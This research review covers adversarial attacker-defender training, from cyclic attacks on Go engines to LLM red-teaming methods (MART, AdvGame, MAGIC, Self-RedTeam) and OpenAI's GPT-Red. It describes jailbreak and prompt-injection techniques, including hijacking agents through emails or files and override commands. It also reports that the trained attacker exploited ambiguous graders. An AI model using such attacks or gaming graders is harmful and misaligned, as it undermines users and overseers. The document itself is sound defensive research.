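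The effect of shared ancestry is harder to assess. Attackers 1 to 9 all descend from the original cyclic attacker and all use rings, though they vary the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. Attacker 2, for example, puts a very large group inside, and attacker 9 a small diamond. A pool from several ancestors might have covered more kinds of attack, and the gift attack shows that other kinds exist, at least against another network. But defender 9 had not mastered even the one type of attack it had seen in every round. It lost to more ring attacks, and one of the fresh attackers came from the same ancestor as the pool.

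This points to poor generalisation. A person who understands one cyclic attack can almost certainly stop them all, whereas the networks seem to learn each variation separately. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network may judge a group's safety with a simple procedure that passes counts of adjacent empty points from stone to stone. This would work in more than 99.9% of positions, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a more complex procedure that also handles rings. He was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, and blamed a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. The transformer's failure is evidence against blaming convolutional networks. The nine rounds also weaken the case for scarce data, because by then nearly a fifth of the defender's new games were against a cyclic attacker. Tseng and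 colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays its equal may have little incentive to explore such positions, and can settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings.

The data don't show whether the defender generalises poorly or had too few rounds. If it learns about only a narrow set of rings in each round, it will need many rounds, and nine may not have been enough. Training fresh attackers with the same budget against each of the nine defenders could help settle this. If their success fell steadily from defender 1 to defender 9, more rounds would probably help. If it levelled off early, the defender would need a better way to learn from each attack. Tseng and colleagues trained fresh attackers only against defender 9. Results against the continuous attacker levelled off, which suggests that the defender needs a better way to learn, but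 they come from a single attacker that trained against a different network.

Tseng and colleagues propose work on both problems. Attack algorithms that need less compute would allow many more rounds, since most of the compute went to the attackers. A defender might generalise from fewer attacks with other training methods, such as latent adversarial training, which perturbs a network's internal activations instead of its inputs. They also suggest PSRO, which might find strategies like the cyclic attack during training and remove the weakness before anyone exploits it.

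## Do language models trained as attacker and defender settle on safe behaviour?

Language models trained as attacker and defender tend to settle, in the sense that the attacker stops making progress against the defender it trains with. But other attacks still succeed against the trained defender, in some tests more than half the time. Theorems show that the defender would be safe at an equilibrium, but no experiment has shown that training reaches one.

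### Rounds and populations

Early experiments alternated between attacker and defender. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) started both from a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They wrote about 2,400 hostile prompts by hand and kept some for testing. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on the prompts that had worked in the previous round, and the defender answered them. Reward models, which predict human ratings, scored the answers. The attacker then trained on the successful prompts, and the defender trained on the answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

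The table gives the percentage of answers that the safety reward model rated unsafe.

| Prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts written by hand | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's test prompts | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

The attacker kept up for two rounds and then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because so few attacks worked that it had become hard to collect enough training data. They expected further progress to need attacks from other sources, such as human testers. One attacker's low success rate is weak evidence that no effective attacks were left. In Go, for example, some attackers failed against defenders that a later attacker beat.

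Human raters also found less improvement than the reward model measured. On the held-out prompts, they judged 17.2% of answers unsafe before training and 8.0% afterwards, a drop of about half, while the reward model measured a drop of 85%. The same reward model had selected the training data, so the defender may partly have learned to meet that model's particular criteria.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied PSRO to the problem. They modelled a multi-turn conversation as a zero-sum game and gave each side a growing population of 3-billion-parameter models. New attackers earned a bonus if their attacks differed in meaning from those of earlier attackers. This was meant to prevent mode collapse, in which an attacker narrows to one kind of attack. In their example of an attacker trained against a fixed defender,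 more than half of the attacks were questions about stealing.

The two sides' mixtures of models provably approach an approximate equilibrium under conditions that include a shrinking diversity bonus. The proof relies on a form of fictitious play that tolerates imperfect best responses as long as the errors also shrink to zero. A developer can't check that the errors do so when each response comes from training a language model. Another limitation is that the guarantee is for a mixture of defenders, while a developer usually wants to release one model.

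### Three ways to train both sides together

Later methods train attacker and defender in a single run, as OpenAI did at production scale with GPT-Red. Three of these methods differ in ways that matter for the theory. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, and *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a third method.

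| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | One model in both roles | Two separate models | Two separate models |
| **Updates** | Both roles at every step | Both models at every step | Defender for 15 steps, then attacker for 15 |
| **Main payoffs** | Zero-sum | General-sum | Zero-sum |
| **Judge** | Labels each response | Compares two responses | Labels each response |

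In all three, the attacker receives a seed prompt, which may be harmful or benign, and rewrites it without changing its intent. The attacker tries to make the defender comply if the seed is harmful and refuse if it is benign. Without the benign seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything.

Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory. However, Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing goals pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions. Liu and colleagues found it important to normalise the rewards for each role separately. None of the three papers compares shared and separate parameters with everything else held the same, so the effect of sharing alone remains unknown.

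Using separate models for attacker and defender has its own difficulty, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues started their attacker from a version of Llama with its refusals removed. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies that included the reasoning behind each rewrite.

### Why a defender at equilibrium would be safe

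The theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns a game in which a judge gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ between $-1$ and 1. An unsafe response gets $-1$ and a safe one gets at least 0. The defender's objective is to maximise the reward, and the attacker's is to minimise it. The theorem states that at any Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

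The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe response to some prompt $x_0$.
2. An attacker who always sent $x_0$ would hold the defender to $-1$. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as this, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is also $-1$.
3. A defender that refused every prompt would get at least 0. The defender would therefore gain by changing strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

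The proof treats the response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their words at random. Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt A, to which the best response is a refusal worth 0. To prompt B, the defender gives a safe, helpful answer worth 1 with probability 0.6 and an unsafe answer worth $-1$ with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.2. The attacker would rather the defender get 0 than 0.2, so it keeps sending A. The defender never receives B, so a better response to B wouldn't raise its payoff. Neither side can gain by changing alone, yet the defender would answer B unsafely 40% of the time.

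At equilibrium, the defender may still give a worse answer than it could, but only to prompts that the attacker never sends. On prompts the attacker does send, the defender would gain by always giving the better answer. Real users may send prompts that the training attacker didn't, so they may get the worse answers.

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. Because the defender sees the attacker's prompt before responding, its strategy must be optimal for each possible prompt separately. Game theorists call this a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium. The pair of strategies in the example is not one, because the defender could earn a higher reward on prompt B. The new theorem assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback response with a reward of at least 0. The defender then uses only responses with the highest available reward, which must also be at least 0, so every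 response it might give is safe.

This proof does not depend on the attacker, because a defender that gives the highest-scoring response to every possible prompt does at least as well as one that refuses, whoever sends the prompts. The stronger conclusion therefore comes from the much stronger assumption that the defender is already optimal on prompts it has never seen. The theorem leaves open the difficult question of whether training against an attacker produces such a defender.

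### Testing the assumptions

Both theorems describe an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues say explicitly. Their training also adds rewards for using the right format and keeping the intent of the seed prompt, which are not part of the theorem's zero-sum payoff. They interpret these rewards as approximate constraints on each player, and argue that if the penalties for breaking the constraints are large enough, training still aims for something close to an equilibrium of the constrained game. The guarantee then covers only attackers who obey the constraints, which real attackers don't have to do.

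The second assumption, that a safe response always exists, is reasonable if a refusal counts as safe, but it depends on how the developer sets the rewards. In MAGIC, the defender earns 1 for a harmless response and $-1$ for a harmful one, plus 0.5 for correctly deciding whether to refuse or $-0.5$ for deciding wrongly. The assumption holds with these weights because refusing always earns a positive reward, $1-0.5=0.5$ on a benign prompt and 1.5 on a harmful one. It would fail if the penalty for wrongly refusing were larger than the reward for being harmless, or if a refusal could itself do harm, as it might in a medical emergency.

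Both theorems also define safety by the judge's rating. If the judge wrongly approves a harmful response, the defender can be unsafe at equilibrium and still meet either theorem's definition.

Wen and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent the 320 plain harmful requests of HarmBench, a standard safety test, to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. MAGIC reduced the share of harmful responses from 25.0% to 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard, which was also the training judge, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% according to GPT-4o. The judges also disagreed about the Self-RedTeam defender, whose usual training judge was WildGuard rather than Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard rated 4.7% of its responses harmful, while GPT-4o rated 19.4% harmful. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's finer and stricter scoring.

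Liu and colleagues present evidence that their gains are not just an effect of the training judge. A defender trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 measures than one trained with WildGuard, even though WildGuard was the main evaluation judge. Attack success also fell when GPT-4o or HarmBench's own classifier judged the responses. The improvement therefore seems real, but its size depends a good deal on the judge.

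### AdvGame's rewards and its equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum game because they think it makes the attacker's task too easy. Consider a harmful seed prompt. The defender's goal is a deflection, a response that declines the harmful part and offers safe information on a related subject. The attacker could receive the negative of the defender's score, or it could receive a separate score for compliance. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the payoffs would be:

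| Defender's response | Defender's score for deflection | Attacker's score if negated | Attacker's score for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, the attacker gets as much reward from gibberish as from a real jailbreak. If confusing the defender is easier than persuading it, the attacker will learn to do that, and the defender will get little practice at recognising disguised requests. AdvGame therefore gives the attacker the opposite goal instead of the negated score. On harmful seeds, the defender tries to deflect and the attacker tries to make it comply. On benign seeds, the defender tries to comply and the attacker tries to make it deflect, so gibberish no longer earns the attacker a reward on either kind of seed.

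Because of the swap, the defender does not train against attacks that cause gibberish, much as the lenient defence was never trained against the severe attack. A developer may accept this if gibberish is a minor failure.

A zero-sum game also doesn't have to reward the attacker for gibberish. Suppose MAGIC's judge labels gibberish as harmless and as not a refusal. On a harmful prompt, the defender then earns $1-0.5=0.5$ and the attacker $-0.5$, compared with 1.5 for the attacker after a successful jailbreak. The problem Paulus and colleagues describe comes from negating a score that treats gibberish and harmful compliance as equally bad. Their ablations don't include a version of AdvGame with negated rewards, so only their argument supports the benefit of the swap.

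They also claim that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium. Each model pays a penalty for moving away from its original version, called the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a given prompt, the defender's best distribution over responses is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

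where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $R$ the reward. The penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so there is exactly one best distribution for each prompt, whatever the attacker does. Once the defender's strategy is fixed, the same reasoning gives the attacker exactly one best strategy.

The argument assumes that a model can choose its probabilities separately for every prompt, which a neural network can't do. It also assumes that the defender knows the seed prompt and whether it was harmful, because the reward depends on both, but the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Suppose an attacker can turn a harmful seed and a benign seed into the same ambiguous question. The defender's best response then depends on how often the attacker uses the question for each purpose, so the defender's problem is no longer independent of the attacker's strategy. The equilibrium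 might still be unique, but this proof doesn't establish that.

A unique equilibrium needn't be safe either, because the KL penalty leaves some probability on every response that the reference model might give. In AdvGame's preference model, the difference in reward between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers one to the other. With $\beta=0.1$, as in the experiments, the equilibrium odds of an unsafe answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by the tenth power of the judge's odds of preferring the unsafe answer. If the judge prefers the safe answer 90% of the time, this factor is $(1/9)^{10}$, or about 3 in 10 billion. If the judge prefers it only 55% of the time, the factor is 0.13, and a reference model that gave the unsafe answer half the time would still give it 12% of the time. Safety at this equilibrium therefore depends on how consistently the judge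 prefers the safer answer. Self-RedTeam's training also includes a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, but its safety theorem omits the penalty.

### How well the defenders resist attack

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame and Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. All figures in the table are percentages. The first two columns give attack success for stored prompts. HarmBench here means a collection of attacks that others had prepared against various models, and DAN is a set of jailbreaks that people shared online. The next three columns give attack success for attacks run against each finished defender. In PAIR and TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites a request after seeing the responses. GCG uses the defender's gradients to search for a string of characters to add to the request, so it needs access to the weights. The last column gives the share of benign but jailbreak-like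 prompts that the defender answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | DAN | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen**, original | 31.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| **Qwen**, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| **Qwen**, AdvGame | 4.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 94.4 |
| **Llama**, original | 25.0 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 98.8 |
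| **Llama**, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 32.3 | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| **Llama**, AdvGame | 7.4 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 |

On Qwen, AdvGame reduced the success rate of the stored HarmBench attacks from 31.6% to 4.7%, and the model also resisted PAIR and TAP well. GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker writes ordinary text, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately left unreadable strings, such as GCG's, out of the defence. As with image classifiers, resistance was strongest against the kind of attack used in training.

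The Llama defender answered 98.8% of benign prompts that look like jailbreaks before training and 69.9% after. On a different test, whose benign questions merely contain alarming words, its rate rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write the difficult benign prompts that would have taught the defender to distinguish harmless prompts from real jailbreaks. Refusals can also make a defender look robust. In a version of AdvGame that used the GRPO algorithm, the Llama defender let through only 9.4% of GCG attacks, but it answered just 45.6% of the benign prompts.

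Results can also vary between training runs. Paulus and colleagues trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam with the public code, and it answered 72.8% of the benign prompts. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own version on the same kind of prompt.

A model can also reach this level of safety without a language model trained to attack it. Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame on Llama with a published model that used latent adversarial training, the method Tseng and colleagues suggested trying in Go. The published model had a similar HarmBench rate (7.0%) and answered a similar share of benign prompts (68.0%), and no DAN attack succeeded against it. But it was less useful in general, scoring 20.7 on a test of difficult user requests, compared with 41.0 for AdvGame. The two models started from slightly different versions of Llama.

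Wen and colleagues ran their own adaptive attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their table includes AutoDAN-turbo, which builds up a library of strategies as it attacks. The figures are again attack success in percent:

| Defender | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.6 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 63.8 | 75.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.4 | 22.5 | 31.9 | 40.0 | 66.9 |
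| MAGIC | 13.4 | 11.3 | 25.3 | 35.6 | 54.7 |

MAGIC did better than Self-RedTeam against every attack, but the strongest attack still succeeded more than half the time. MAGIC's apparent resistance to GCG is hard to interpret because GCG's search made the prompts less effective than the plain request. Wen and colleagues limited the search to 50 steps, and a longer one might have worked better. In a test that tried ten strategies per request in conversations of several turns, at least one strategy succeeded for 85.4% of requests against MAGIC and 94.9% against the original model.

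The two tables don't show whether AdvGame or MAGIC is better, because the attack settings and judges differ.

### How much does training the attacker add?

If safety came mainly from the contest between attacker and defender, freezing the attacker should greatly reduce it. Paulus and colleagues tried this on Qwen by training the attacker only to use the correct format. They also tested two other changes. In one, the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing two. In the other, the current models, rather than a running average of recent versions, generated the training text. WildJailbreak is another collection of stored attacks. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

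| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Separate scores | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No running average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Freezing the attacker roughly doubled the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks but hardly changed the results on HarmBench. The other two changes worsened the results much more. Most of AdvGame's improvement on these tests therefore doesn't require an attacker that learns. A learning attacker might matter more against adaptive attacks, for which the ablation gives no results.

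The large effect of the running average fits the theory, in which the players' average strategies can converge while their current strategies keep changing. But AdvGame averages model parameters rather than strategies, so the theory doesn't directly explain the result.

In MAGIC, training the attacker along with the defender mainly made the defender more useful, while training against a frozen attacker made it refuse more. Wen and colleagues found that WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time after training with a frozen attacker and 19.8% after training both models. But the defender from joint training answered 96.8% of the benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 91.6% for the other defender, and followed ordinary instructions better.

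The evidence for joint training is better in Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues trained one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model through self-play and another on a fixed set of prompts, and gave both the same extra training to preserve conversational ability. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against the self-play model and 50.5% of the time against the other. HarmBench attacks succeeded 6.4% and 8.4% of the time, and the two models performed almost the same on DAN. Before the extra conversational training, self-play took 44% to 48% longer. This comparison replaces the attacker with a dataset, so it doesn't separate the value of having an attacker from the value of letting it learn.

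### Have the two sides really settled?

The training curves look like convergence. In Self-RedTeam, the defender starts badly, then improves until nearly all its responses in training are harmless, while the attacker's success rate falls. A defender trained on fixed prompts reaches almost perfect scores sooner but does worse on new tests, so a curve that levels off near a perfect score is weak evidence of safety against attacks outside training. In AdvGame, the reward curves are smooth for the two versions that learn from preferences and erratic for the GRPO version.

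Reward curves can also mislead because they depend on the judge. When Paulus and colleagues scored responses separately, both players' validation rewards looked better, but the finished defender was less safe. Using a smaller judge also raised the rewards. They suspect the models had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Wen and colleagues ran a more informative test, matching attackers and defenders from different stages of training, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. The attackers improved at first, but the defenders adapted quickly, and further progress became harder for the attackers. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the game stabilising at an equilibrium.

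Another of their experiments suggests a narrower interpretation, that the attacker stopped finding weaknesses while many remained. They gave the trained attacker and an untrained Qwen model the same 600 harmful requests to rewrite once each. Against the original Qwen defender, the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time and the untrained one 37.3%. Against the MAGIC defender, the figures were 9.0% and 10.5%, so training had given the attacker no advantage against the defender it had practised on most. Yet TAP and AutoDAN-turbo, on different requests, beat the MAGIC defender 35.6% and 54.7% of the time.

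Of the five studies, only that of Ma and colleagues tracked exploitability during training. As with PSRO in general, this measurement gives only a lower bound on exploitability. For the three joint-training methods, the closest substitute is attacking the finished defender with PAIR, TAP, GCG and AutoDAN. These attacks were not used in its training, so they can reveal a weakness. But most of them adjust prompts within a small budget, and none trains a new attacking model.

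None of the three joint-training papers reports training a new attacker from scratch against the finished defender, the test that revealed weaknesses in the last defender in Go. The test would need little new setup, because Liu and colleagues already train an attacker against a fixed defender as a baseline, to compare the variety of its attacks with those from self-play. Repeating this training against the finished Self-RedTeam model, from several starting points and with increasing amounts of compute, would show how much a new attacker could still gain.

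## What happened when a laboratory ran attacker-defender training at production scale?

OpenAI's models became much harder to hijack, especially for the attacker that had helped to train them. The company trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. After that training, GPT-Red's attempts to hijack GPT-5.6 through outside content succeeded less than 4% of the time. Attacks from another company's collection succeeded more often. OpenAI has not reported training a new attacker against the finished model, which is the test that the last Go defender failed.

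### The limits on the attacker

GPT-Red trained mainly on two kinds of prompt injection. An indirect injection reaches an agent through an email, web page or file it reads. A direct injection is a user message meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's order never to reveal a PIN. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, but less.

To keep the indirect attacks realistic, Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red edit only one tool response (such as the text returned when the agent opens an email) or a few unprivileged files. The attacks' goals included leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting directories. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke the limits.

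GPT-Red could also test a limited number of attacks on the defender. It sometimes saw everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities the defender had assigned to its words. An outsider attacking somebody else's agent would rarely see that much. In a test, an attacker with no special training found more successful attacks by trying an attack, reading the result and revising than by making the same number of independent attempts. The advantage was clearest when the attacker had many attempts.

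### The training loop and its rewards

Each step of training runs as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker experiments on the defender and submits one final attack. The system throws the experiments away.
3. If the attack breaks the rules, the attacker's reward is zero.
4. Otherwise the system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
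5. Both sides receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

Only some of these games have zero-sum rewards. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, and the attacker tries to raise this score while the defender tries to lower it. The attacker's and defender's rewards for direct injections are often exact opposites too. For indirect injections, the attacker earns a reward if the agent carries out the hostile goal, while the defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's task.

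When an indirect attack merely confuses the agent, the defender therefore loses its reward but the attacker gets none. AdvGame uses a similar rule to keep its attacker from producing gibberish. The rule has the same drawback here, because GPT-Red has no incentive to look for attacks that only disrupt an agent's work. Its failure to hijack a model is therefore little evidence of how easily someone could sabotage that model's work.

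Rewards can also be wrong. In the direct-injection tasks, a program often checks whether the defender broke a rule, and attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules. For example, one system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives first) banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checker counted as a violation. Some of the attacker's measured success in training came from exploiting such ambiguities. OpenAI later revised the grading in these tasks to remove them.

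### A population of defenders

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a set of OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, but they give no absolute compute figure. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the attacker's compute as a share of the defender's, a calculation Tseng and colleagues made for Go.

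OpenAI also ran a slower loop around this one, a form of iterated adversarial training with one model release per round. For about six months before GPT-Red, it trained a series of weaker attackers and used their attacks in training each new production model. The paper dates the start of this practice to GPT-5.2, while the announcement dates it to GPT-5.3.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse. Adding defenders that were each robust to different attacks encouraged it to search for each one's weakness. To demonstrate this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, which they interpret as evidence that the attacker had tailored its attacks to individual defenders.

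An attack's failure to transfer can reasonably be read as a sign that it was tailored to one defender, but it can also mean that the second defender is more robust. The evidence for tailoring is strongest when attacks that work on model A fail against model B and attacks that work on B fail against A. The demonstration also has no matching result for an attacker trained on one defender, so it doesn't measure how much training on a population of defenders helped.

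In PSRO, each player trains against a mixture of opponents without knowing which one it has drawn. GPT-Red has an advantage over a PSRO attacker because it can question the defender before committing to an attack, so it can learn a separate response to each defender. Switching between models at random would therefore give a developer little protection against such an attacker.

### Progress or cycling?

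The most detailed evidence on how the attacker and defender change during training comes from controlled experiments on direct injections. The attacker began as an internal model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, while more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later.

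A curve like this could also come from cycling, as in the three-by-three game. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. As in Go, the attacker kept gaining abilities instead of returning to earlier strategies. An attacker trained alone became good against the defender it trained against, but it did worse against others and was more prone to mode collapse.

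The defender's average robustness on held-out direct injections also rose roughly steadily during training. Wallace and colleagues compared three sources of attacks: a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker that kept learning. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. This is better evidence for training both sides together than the AdvGame and MAGIC experiments provided.

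The comparison may overstate the benefit of self-play, though. Of the six direct-injection benchmarks that Wallace and colleagues describe, one comes from outside OpenAI, and the other five consist largely or entirely of attacks that OpenAI's own trained attackers produced. A defender that practised against a trained attacker should have an advantage on those five.

### What GPT-5.6 learned

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the company finished training the attacker before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in this contest. Because GPT-5.6 trained on those injections, GPT-Red is a known attacker for it. In Go, a defender's results against known attackers poorly predicted its results against new ones.

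Wallace and colleagues tested how far the training generalised by holding back some of the material. They measured how often each attack in a set worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which an agent edits files and runs commands. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every held-out set and 89% in the set where it did best. These attacks had all succeeded before, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary injection works, but they do show that the model's resistance extended to stronger attacks and to settings that were not in its training.

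The largest gain was against attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Much else changed between those two models, and OpenAI did not train a version of GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks for comparison. Training on the attacks probably caused most of this specific gain, since an early version of GPT-Red had discovered this type of attack and OpenAI then trained against it. GPT-Red's contribution to the broader gains is harder to separate from the effect of using a more capable model.

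OpenAI tested general abilities and the handling of legitimate requests and found no loss in either, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the model refusing more often.

### Known attacker, old attacks, outside attacks

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's repeat of a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the original, a large competition in which people tried to plant instructions that would hijack AI agents. The organisers and co-authors include staff of the security company Gray Swan, several AI laboratories, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. OpenAI copied the contest's scenarios and had GPT-Red, which had not trained on them, attack them.

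Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. This result is hard to compare directly with that of Nasr and colleagues, who found that people did better than automated search, because they counted a case as broken if any participant broke it, whereas the GPT-Red paper compares average success rates. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

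After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item for sale at that price and cancel another customer's order. Because GPT-Red is such a strong attacker, its failures against GPT-5.6 are better evidence of robustness than the failures of the weak attackers in the middle rounds of the Go experiment.

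Attack success rates on the contest scenarios fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates for three versions of GPT-5.6: 3.77% for Sol, the flagship, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest. These are shares of attempts, so they are not directly comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios. OpenAI ran the tests without the extra safeguards used in released products.

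The next table sorts the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol by where the attacks came from and whether the attacker could adjust them to the model.

| Source of attacks | Adjusted to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | Yes | 3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red, direct injections | Yes | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red, held-out stored attacks | No | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
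| People, 2025 contest | No | None succeeded |
| Gray Swan's 2026 collection | No | 27.0% success within 15 attempts per scenario |
| Jailbreaks over several turns, from internal exercises | Yes | About as robust as GPT-5.5 |

The two rows of outside injections show different results. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest, none worked, though the grader wrongly scored one as a success. The Gray Swan figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the next model. It is based on 1,810 attacks from the first half of 2026, in coding, computer use and other tool use. Gray Swan chose these attacks from a larger set and allowed up to 15 attempts, which makes the test harder. Even so, a perfect score on the 2025 attacks was a poor guide to performance on attacks from the next few months. Neither set was written to target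 GPT-5.6.

Another limit is that, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), jailbreak attackers that adapt over a conversation did about as well against Sol as against GPT-5.5. This may be because GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on long conversations.

None of these tests meets the standard that the Go experiment set. GPT-Red adjusts its attacks by querying GPT-5.6, which satisfies the main demand of Nasr and colleagues, that the attacker should move second. But it trained against older models, and nobody has reported what happens if it continues training against GPT-5.6.

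### How small failure rates add up

A 3.77% success rate still matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a sizable number of attacks would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts.

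Attempts aren't independent, however. Superalign, citing Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If attempts were independent, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100%. Some situations evidently resist attack much better than others, so repeated attempts in the same situation achieve less than independent ones would. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

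The same model let through no attacks in 200 attempts when it worked on code with a restricted set of terminal tools. A single robustness figure for a model can therefore mislead, because robustness depends on the tools available to the agent and the number of attempts.

### Other loops

OpenAI runs similar loops for its products. Blockchain News' *Automated Red Teaming in AI Security* describes an earlier one for ChatGPT Atlas, the company's web browser agent. That loop combined an attacker trained by reinforcement learning with rapid fixes for whatever the attacker found. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that work on many different requests. It planned to continue the search after release, reproducing each reported jailbreak, fixing the weakness and testing again. Some of the fixes are in classifiers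 and other safeguards around the model, so such a loop can make the product safer without making the model itself more robust.

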